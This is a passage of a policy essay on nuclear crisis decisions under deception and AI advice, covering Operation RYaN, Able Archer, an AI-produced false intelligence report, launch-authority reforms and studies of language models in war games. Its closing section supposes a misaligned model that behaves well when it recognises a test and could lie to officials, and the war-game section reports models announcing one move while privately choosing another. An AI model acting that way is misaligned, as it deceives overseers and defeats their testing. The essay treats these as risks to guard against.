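Waiting for the deadline shows whether an attack is real only if the leader can find out whether anything has exploded. Satellites provide the fastest evidence. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere gives off a double flash, because the shock wave briefly hides the fireball, and a pulse of radio energy. Both signals travel at the speed of light, so sensors on GPS and other satellites detect them almost at once.

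Other evidence takes longer to arrive. Seismic waves reach instruments 1,000 km away in about two minutes, though an explosion high in the air shakes the ground much less than one at the surface. Low-frequency sound takes most of an hour to travel that far. Radioactive particles may take days to reach a detector, but they are the best proof that an explosion was nuclear. The Modern War Institute at West Point describes how American and British weather aircraft caught such particles on paper filters in the days and weeks after the first Soviet test. Some senior American officials still doubted that the Soviet Union had the bomb.

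Evidence from only one kind of sensor can leave an event unexplained no matter how long analysts study it. In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash over the ocean south of Africa, and experts still disagree about whether it was a secret nuclear test.

That flash and the first Soviet test both came from remote places. An attack on American missile fields or cities would have millions of witnesses and would cut power and telephone lines across whole regions. Showing that nothing has happened is even easier, since officers can call the base that the missiles supposedly destroyed. A deceiver would have to forge several kinds of physical evidence and silence everyone at the target. This might be possible for a short time at one isolated site, so a reported attack on a single remote base deserves more patience than a reported attack on 400 silos.

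A deceiver could also try to move the deadline by reporting a new wave of missiles whenever the last one failed to land. Each false report should make the next less believable. A government that had decided beforehand to wait for an explosion would not have to judge each new report.

The deadline is no help if a bomb really does go off and someone blames the wrong country.

### Three and a half years of looking for an attack

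In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union searched for signs of a surprise attack that NATO was not planning. The search became known as Operation RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". In March 1981, Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told his officers that they must not miss the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. The National Security Archive (2018), which published the speech, notes that he had no evidence that NATO intended one.

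The KGB's Operation RYAN was meant to gain time. A directive of February 1983 told KGB stations abroad that detecting early signs of an attack would lengthen the "period of anticipation" that the Soviet Union needed in order to respond. It listed 20 tasks, such as checking how much blood was in blood banks and what church leaders were doing. Stations had to report on some of these at least every two weeks. A few of the signs, such as activity at missile depots, might have revealed a real attack, but many others would have revealed very little.

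A long list of weak signs produces false evidence even without deception. If each of 20 signs had a one in ten chance of looking alarming for innocent reasons in any fortnight, at least one would look alarming in 88 per cent of fortnights. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who secretly worked for Britain, later said that his colleagues sent Moscow alarming reports they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them.

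In September 1984 Viktor Chebrikov, the head of the KGB, still said its most important task was not to miss a nuclear strike. If false beliefs took ten days on average to expose, almost none would last three and a half years. The model greatly underestimates how long a belief like this one can last, since no single observation could refute it. Nobody had to deceive the KGB into this belief. An AI system told to search for signs of attack could produce the same steady supply of alarming coincidences from much more data, even if it worked as its designers intended.

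### The dispute over Able Archer

In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. KGB headquarters had warned its stations that a real attack might come disguised as manoeuvres. According to a British report reproduced by the National Security Archive (2025), NATO had also changed its message formats that year and simulated the move from normal readiness to general alert. American signals intelligence then reported that a Soviet air army had gone on an alert that "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons".

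Leonard Perroots, a US Air Force intelligence general in Europe, advised against raising the alert level of American forces in response. Unredacted's *The Able Archer 83 War Scare* (2013) quotes NATO's account that the exercise ended with a second round of imaginary nuclear strikes on the morning of 11 November. The Soviet alert ended too. The end of the exercise set a deadline for any fear that it concealed an attack, and that deadline passed quietly because Perroots did not give Soviet officers real preparations to observe.

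Historians disagree about how close this came to war. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, after more than 75 interviews, had "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried. The board thought at least some Soviet forces had been preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO strike. The CIA had concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict. Nate Jones rejects that judgement, citing documents declassified since. A later CIA study could not determine how much of the war scare was real fear and how much Soviet officials had created or used for their own ends.

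Miles (2020) gives the best sceptical account in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, which draws on the archives of former Warsaw Pact countries. He found that RYaN was far from operational in November 1983 and that Soviet leaders never thought the exercise hid an attack. He quotes Andropov telling the East German security minister in 1981 that the United States was "preparing for war" but "not willing to start a war".

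Both accounts can be largely right because they rely on evidence about different people. There is good evidence that some air and missile units raised their readiness, but only weak evidence that the Soviet leadership considered striking first. The National Security Archive, which believes the scare was real, says there is no sign that a launch was imminent. Most likely, a false suspicion raised the alert level of some forces but did not bring the leadership close to a decision to launch.

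If Miles is right, there is reason to be encouraged about the value of more time, since poor intelligence reached Moscow for years without persuading the leaders to act on it. But those years of reports had prepared Soviet officers to interpret an exercise as an attack, if the board is right. Time did not correct the original belief in either case.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Schuler (2026) gives the fullest summary in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*.

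An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Readers saw a familiar format and apparently assumed that the usual work had gone into it.

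The false claim passed through analysis, drafting, circulation and operational planning before anyone checked it against the underlying intelligence. When officials did, they discovered the mistake, but by then armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air.

CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. One source said that the report "almost started a war", which is a guess about how China would have reacted to a boarding. Still, the episode is good evidence about how AI errors spread. It is less informative about deception, because nobody was trying to keep the mistake from being discovered. The original intelligence still contradicted the report, and a competent deceiver would have tried to alter that intelligence too.

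A second error from the same war lasted far longer. American forces accidentally struck an Iranian girls' school that had once belonged to a neighbouring military base. Defense One (2026) reports that, according to the Pentagon's preliminary investigation, the school was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting software, helped planners do hours or days of work in seconds, faster than people could check each step.

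The belief that the school was a military building had been wrong for about ten years, and it went uncorrected because, as far as anyone has reported, nobody re-examined the evidence in time. Officials corrected the new belief about the ship's cargo because someone did re-examine the evidence in time.

### Who makes better use of the delay

A delay gives investigators time to find evidence that the deceiver does not control. In October 2022 Russia alleged that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive packed with radioactive material. Polina Sinovets argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that this disinformation campaign risked a war between Russia and NATO. Ukraine invited the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect. The agency's inspectors visited three sites and reported on 3 November that they had found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity. This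 was 11 days after Russia's defence minister first raised the allegation with Western governments.

The allegation was easier to test than most because it concerned places that inspectors could enter, and Ukraine wanted them there. Western governments had also rejected it from the start. If a claim is about what a rival's leaders have privately decided, there is no site for inspectors to visit.

The deceiver can use the same days to add supporting evidence. A single forged report might look odd, but it will look much more credible if fake videos, leaked messages and rumours from apparently separate sources appear to confirm it. *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Dumbacher, 2025), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, explains why this could affect a nuclear decision. Officials trying to verify an attack would look at recent statements by foreign leaders, social media and foreign news, as well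 as classified data. Deepfakes (convincing false videos, images or recordings) could mislead them in the first three. Dumbacher gives the example of a president who watches a deepfake and then mistakes a Russian missile test for the start of an attack.

Deepfakes have already appeared in wars. Soon after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, one showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their weapons. In 2023 another convinced some people that Putin had announced full mobilisation. Neither is known to have changed a military decision, and faking a public speech is easier than deceiving an intelligence agency. But a fake doesn't have to deceive the agency if a leader sees it first. Dumbacher worries that leaders may trust what appears on their own phones over what analysts tell them.

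Widespread fakery can also make people distrust the true evidence that would correct a false belief. In Defense One's article *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, an American counter-intelligence official said that "every source of information will become increasingly suspect". A leader who already expects an attack could dismiss a genuine photograph of quiet missile bases as another fake.

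Whether a deception succeeds depends partly on whether investigators expose it before launch. Suppose that exposing it would take ten days on average, and convincing the leader would take five. The investigators would expose it before the leader was convinced only a third of the time. If crews then needed three days to ready the missiles, investigators who kept working would expose the deception before launch in about half of all cases. A 30-day delay would raise this to 97 per cent.

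De-alerting gives investigators a second chance to detect a deception after it has convinced the leader. But this works only if at least one check stays sound and officials keep looking for errors after the leader has decided. They may find that hard if their careers depend on agreeing with the leader.

### Calling the other capital

The supposed attacker may be the quickest source of outside evidence. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, which carries text rather than speech. Dumbacher writes that no hotline connects Washington and Beijing, although their governments agreed in 1998 on a link between leaders and in 2008 on one between defence ministries. Such links are useful only if someone answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

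A denial is weak evidence by itself, since a government about to attack would also deny it. The call becomes useful when the other leader offers something that an attacker would be reluctant to give. Suppose an innocent government would allow a snap inspection of its missile bases eight times out of ten, and a government preparing an attack only one time in ten. If the caller initially put the probability of an attack at 50 per cent, acceptance would lower it to about 11 per cent and refusal would raise it to about 82 per cent. An innocent government that refused for ordinary reasons of secrecy would therefore make an attack seem more likely.

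A missile alarm leaves no time for inspections, but the two leaders could still agree to stay on the phone until the warheads were due to arrive. Neither would need to trust the other for longer than half an hour.

People can also lie or be impersonated in direct contact. Russia spread its dirty-bomb allegation partly through telephone calls from its defence minister to his American, British, French and Turkish counterparts. The Lowy Institute describes how someone imitated the voice of Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, to try to get information from his counterparts. The official who spoke to Defense One said that fakes can now fool the people who know the real person best. Leaders should therefore not rely on recognising a voice. An encrypted text link with keys exchanged in advance is harder to imitate, and staff in each capital can confirm through a separate channel that their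 leader is taking part.

Contact also does more to ease long-held fears if it begins before an alarm. After the 1983 scare, Ronald Reagan wondered whether the Soviets were frightened of the United States and wrote that he would "like to go face to face & explore this with them", according to documents published by the National Security Archive. He did not meet a Soviet leader until November 1985.

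### Making the time useful

Dumbacher proposes that the United States require a period in which intelligence professionals validate the information behind a nuclear decision. She argues that accuracy should come before speed because American forces could still retaliate after an attack. The right length for this period depends on the claim being checked. An hour would be enough for a reported missile attack on the United States, provided the government is willing to wait for impact. A claim about secret preparations might take weeks to check.

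The investigators would need the original sensor readings, intercepts and documents, because a summary may contain the error they are looking for. In the case of the Chinese ship, anyone who checked only the finished report would have found nothing wrong with it. Labels help people know what to check. Dumbacher notes that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the US government, already labels its reports when a machine has generated the content. But a label doesn't show whether the content is true, and a corrupted system could leave it off.

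Some of the investigators should be assigned to disprove the claim, with the authority to stop an operation while they try. RYaN, by contrast, had officers look for signs of an attack and gave them no reason to report that there were none. A government could also make a claim about a rival's intentions lapse after a fixed number of weeks unless analysts found new support for it from a separate source. A deceiver might supply the new evidence, but would risk exposure each time.

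Forces also need to stay calm during the delay. If Perroots had recommended an alert in 1983, Soviet officers would have seen genuine American preparations and had better grounds for their fear.

The government must also decide beforehand what to do if the waiting period ends and nobody knows whether the report is true. If the leader may then launch, a deceiver will know how long the deception has to last. A safer rule is that an unresolved report never justifies a launch, however long it has gone unrefuted.

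## One decision-maker and AI-shaped advice

A government can adopt the rule that an unresolved report never justifies a launch, but a leader with sole authority can set that rule aside. Engineers would call such a leader a single point of failure, meaning a part whose failure makes the whole system fail because nothing else checks it or takes over.

If a country has taken its missiles off alert and renounced first use, its leader can still break the pledge with an order that nobody else has to approve. The leader can also order crews to put the missiles back on alert, which removes the physical delay without breaking any promise. The leader's advisers may all depend on one assessment of what the enemy is doing, and if it is false, they will all be wrong.

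Other countries have similar weaknesses. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) notes that only the chairman of China's Central Military Commission, who is also the Communist Party leader, can order a nuclear launch. Russia's president needs a co-signature from one of two other officials. According to McDermott's *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* (2026), many newer nuclear powers have regimes built around one person, where institutions do less to restrain the leader's biases. One bias she lists is the illusion of validity, or overconfidence in a judgement because the evidence seems to fit together. A good deception would exploit this bias by supplying consistent evidence.

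During the war with Iran, Slovic and McDermott (2026) warned in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* that the American president had many of the psychological traits that could lead to unwise nuclear use.

### A second official's consent

In 2018 Richard Betts, a political scientist, and Matthew Waxman, a law professor, proposed requiring two officials to certify any presidential order to use nuclear weapons first. The defense secretary would certify that the order was valid, and the attorney general that it was legal. The present procedure would still apply to retaliation.

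Opponents can object that the Constitution makes the president commander in chief, and that officials who owe their jobs to the president are unlikely to refuse. The president could dismiss one who did. But finding a compliant replacement takes time and would alarm other people in the government, and those effects are partly intended.

The bigger problem is that the officials would probably have read the same intelligence as the president. Suppose a second official would block 80 per cent of mistaken orders that came from the president's own judgement, such as those given in anger or to end a war quickly, but only 10 per cent of those based on a false report that the official also believed. An official with separate evidence might block 60 per cent of the orders based on false reports.

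| Share of mistaken orders caused by false reports | Blocked if both rely on the same briefing | Blocked if the second official has separate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 78% |
| 50% | 45% | 70% |
| 90% | 17% | 62% |

The percentages are invented, but they illustrate that requiring a second signature works well against a reckless president. If false reports become the main danger, the requirement loses most of its value unless the second official has another source of information.

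Psychologists have tested whether a second person catches a machine's mistakes. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone on a simulated flight task. The crews were just as likely as individuals to follow an automated aid's wrong instruction despite contradictory readings from other instruments, and to miss a problem that the aid failed to report. Training people about automation bias made them follow fewer wrong instructions but didn't help them notice what the aid had missed.

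A second official can help even if he believes the report. He might accept that the enemy is preparing to attack but think a nuclear strike is the wrong response, or an illegal one. A deceiver who had tailored false information to the president's fears would also have to persuade someone with different fears.

### Separate rules for first use and retaliation

Betts and Waxman's stricter procedure would apply only to first use, like the bill that bars first use without Congress. They argue that a first strike is rarely too urgent for the president to consult anyone, while a president who wants to launch before incoming missiles land has only minutes.

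But somebody has to decide which procedure applies, based on the warning. A false report of incoming missiles would move the president from the strict procedure to the quick one. The deceiver would not need to persuade the defense secretary or the attorney general, because nobody would consult them.

A government could close this gap the same way as with a no-first-use pledge, by counting any launch before a confirmed nuclear explosion as first use. It could also let any of several officials pause a launch but none order one alone, which would make a launch easier to stop than to start. Someone could exploit this to delay a justified retaliation, but a country with submarines hidden at sea could still retaliate after the delay.

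### Separate teams of advisers

A second official needs a separate assessment. Two teams could work on the same question without seeing each other's answers. One could use the military's AI tools while the other worked from the original images and intercepts, with different software or none. The president would receive both conclusions and an explanation of any disagreement.

The teams might be less independent than they seemed. Two commercial products can run on the same model, and two groups of analysts can rely on the same intercept. A president can also ignore the team whose answer is less welcome. In a missile alarm, a separate team would have time for little more than calling the radar stations.

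### Consent to re-alert

The order to re-alert is probably the best place to require a second signature. Crews need at least two and a half hours to ready the first silo missiles, so another half hour of consultation would do little harm. Betts and Waxman had no reason to cover this order, because American missiles were already on alert.

A leader might object that one hesitant official could leave the country exposed while a rival re-alerted its forces. To reduce that risk, the leader could keep sole authority over steps that only protect weapons, such as sending submarines to sea. Resetting safety switches or reinstalling warheads would need a second official's consent.

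The consent could also expire after, say, three days, and crews would then have to take the missiles off alert again unless both officials renewed the order. A deceiver would have to keep both officials convinced, and the officials would have a scheduled occasion to admit a mistake. Without one, a leader who has re-alerted the missiles because of a false report may prefer to leave them on alert.

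### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

All these reforms would work better if the AI itself gave cautious advice. The most widely reported evidence on whether it does comes from a King's College London study, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which language models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Payne used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21.

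On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then announced an intended action and privately chose its actual one, which could differ. Both sides moved simultaneously and had 30 options, from complete surrender through conventional attacks to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved some concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

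The models faced a deadline in 12 of the games. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. If it explains much of the difference, time pressure can distort the machine's advice as well as the president's judgement, and longer decision times would improve both. Claude was about equally aggressive with and without a deadline, so extra time would not make every model more cautious.

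### What the 95 per cent figure measures

These results do not measure how often AI would recommend a nuclear strike, although the headlines made it sound as if they did. *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains that the game imitated accidents by sometimes replacing a model's chosen action, always with a more aggressive one. The chance of this was 5 to 15 per cent once a model acted at the nuclear level. There were 46 accidents in the 21 games, and they caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars, as Payne's paper also reports. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

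The scoring also rewarded aggression, because the side that escalated further generally gained territory. A model that escalated may have been playing the game well, so its escalation is weak evidence of what it would advise a government whose aim was to survive.

The 95 per cent is also a share of games, in which the two sides together made an average of about 31 choices. According to the LessWrong essay, even the most aggressive model chose nuclear strikes on military facilities, or anything more severe, in at most 11 per cent of its actions. If every choice carried an independent 11 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 97 per cent of games would include it at least once.

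AI Frontiers also objects to the premise, arguing that no political leader would hand over such a decision or blindly follow a machine's advice. That is a good reason not to treat the games as a forecast of machines starting wars. It is less reassuring about advice, because a leader can be influenced by an assessment without knowing that AI helped write it.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that comes closer to an adviser's situation. It gave eight models 151 scenarios written by international relations experts, with real countries as the decision-makers. Each model answered every version of every question five times. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers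 were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

The models gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, though the researchers shuffled the options each time, which may explain some of the variation. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models chose nuclear options more often when the researchers added sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike. Jensen and colleagues also cite an experiment in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

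This inconsistency concerns a president more directly than the 95 per cent figure does. An aide who asks a model once cannot tell whether it would have answered differently a minute later, and one who wants a particular recommendation could keep asking until the model gave it, then pass on only that answer. Newer models have replaced those in both studies and may behave differently, so anyone relying on such advice would need to repeat the tests on the version in use.

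### Advice that misleads without being false

An AI system can push a leader toward a bad decision without giving any false information. Writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current systems could do this by overwhelming leaders with information and amplifying the blind spots in human judgement.

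One of these blind spots is psychic numbing, the failure of people's feelings to keep pace with the number of victims. Slovic and Lin describe an experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults considered a hypothetical ground war with Iran. The United States could win it conventionally, or end it sooner with no further American deaths by dropping a nuclear weapon on a city. In the group told that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 per cent preferred it to continuing the war, compared with 27.6 per cent in the group told that it would kill 2 million.

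The participants then saw both strikes side by side. Support for killing 2 million people fell to 5.1 per cent, but total support for some nuclear strike rose to 40 per cent, because killing 100,000 now looked moderate. The participants were ordinary citizens answering a survey, and a president with advisers might react differently. But every number in the survey was accurate within the scenario, so whoever writes the list of options can make a nuclear strike more attractive without giving false information, just by adding a worse strike.

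AI may increasingly write the list of options that leaders choose from in a crisis. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, worries that algorithms will give commanders under pressure menus of responses that omit more creative solutions. The order in which options arrive could matter too. AI Frontiers notes that leaders under time pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first days and later dropped them. In a future crisis, AI is likely to draft the first options because it is fastest.

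Slovic and Lin also describe an AI system that correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move, and a worried official who reads this as possible preparation for an attack. More accurate sensors would not prevent that mistake. The official would need context, such as whether the launchers move like this every month, and might not find it among hundreds of other reports.

*Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference paper, suggests that AI decision support may systematically bias leaders toward aggression, partly by speeding up decisions to use force. That is plausible, but there is little direct evidence from real nuclear staffs, who work in secret. AI Frontiers reports that only 3 per cent of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". But this scepticism gives little protection if readers don't know that AI produced a report, as happened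 with the false report about the Chinese ship in 2026.

### What "human in the loop" leaves open

All the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have promised in some form to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions.

The American promise began as a minor addition to a policy document. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, former official Chris McGuire recalls suggesting it at the White House in 2021. Pentagon staff found it odd because they couldn't see why anyone would let AI make such a decision. The promise then appeared in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review.

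In November 2024 President Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping jointly affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on the issue at the National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that he would not call this an agreement; the two governments had put the same sentence in their separate accounts of a meeting. McGuire added that people often misread these commitments as a ban on AI in nuclear command. He thinks AI has to be used throughout it, especially in early warning, and that only the decision to use the weapons must stay with the president.

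The sentence shared with China therefore specifies who decides but doesn't limit what that person is told. The American wording goes further because it covers "informing" the president, but it sets no standard for what the human must do. An officer who reads an AI-written summary and forwards it without checking the evidence is still in the loop. Britain promises human political control "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which already allows for AI in those systems.

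American law has the same gap. According to AI Frontiers, Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025 calls for a human in the loop in nuclear decisions. UN General Assembly resolutions can express wide support for the principle but cannot bind the nuclear powers. ICAN, the campaign that promoted the treaty banning nuclear weapons, accepts in *AI and the absurdity of nuclear deterrence* (2026) that there is strong international agreement on human control of launch decisions, but points out that AI is entering the systems around those decisions anyway.

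The false alarm of 1979, caused by an exercise, shows how a leader could keep full authority and still be badly misled. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin argues that an AI system combining all the early-warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the exercise for a real attack, because a realistic exercise produces the same data a real attack would.

Military use of AI is spreading faster than public rules for it. The head of Strategic Command said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to its mission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025) cites Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists as saying that, as far as outsiders could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether or how to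 use AI in nuclear command.

Messmer suggests extending the Biden-Xi statement to every nuclear-armed state, including Israel and North Korea, but this would not improve the information any leader received. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) offer a more useful test in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*. They would increase oversight of any military system whose AI contributes to decisions or advice about lethal force, with or without human supervision. A tool that drafts a president's options would qualify even though it cannot launch weapons.

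Lin doubts that states could verify an international limit on AI in nuclear systems, even with very intrusive inspections, so he relies mainly on limits that each state sets for itself. He considers AI less risky when mistakes have small consequences, people have time to review the output, and there are clear standards for judging it. Predicting when a missile part will fail meets those conditions, but telling a president whether an attack has begun meets almost none.

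### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent check of how well a country's nuclear systems prevent accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for every nuclear-armed state to carry out these reviews periodically and examine AI as part of them. Earlier reviews could assume that equipment behaved largely as designed, that human judgement was central and that engineers could test a technology adequately before using it. AI may undermine all these assumptions. Nuclear officers and the developers of advanced AI models also rarely understand each other's work.

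Outsiders cannot say whether past reviews have made a mistaken launch less likely, because little is public about what those reviews achieved. An American review in the early 1990s, led by the former diplomat Jeane Kirkpatrick, reportedly resulted in a new lock on missile submarines that crews can open only with a code sent from outside. Like other launch locks, it guards against an unauthorised launch but not a mistaken one. Congress later required another review, but few of its findings are public.

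They are still the most practical remedy for shared false information, because they do not require a treaty or a rival's cooperation. Reviewers could list every AI tool that contributes to warnings, intelligence and nuclear options, including tools that analysts use informally. They could also trace a sample of past briefings back to the original evidence. Kimball would add regular military reports on the AI tools, and independent audits.

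Exercises could also measure whether a second signature would help. Suppose reviewers plant 100 false reports, and the president's stand-in believes 20 of them. If a second official also believes 20 but only four are the same reports, the two are mostly making different mistakes and can correct each other. If 18 are the same, the second official adds almost nothing. The reviewers should then look for a source both officials rely on and give one of them a different source.

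Such a review would soon go out of date. A military might update its software every few weeks, and an update could change how a model weighs evidence, so any major change should lead to new tests. A misaligned model might also behave well in an exercise that it recognised as a test. Reviewers would therefore have to check that officials could still get accurate information if the model failed or lied. They could, for example, switch it off without warning partway through an exercise.
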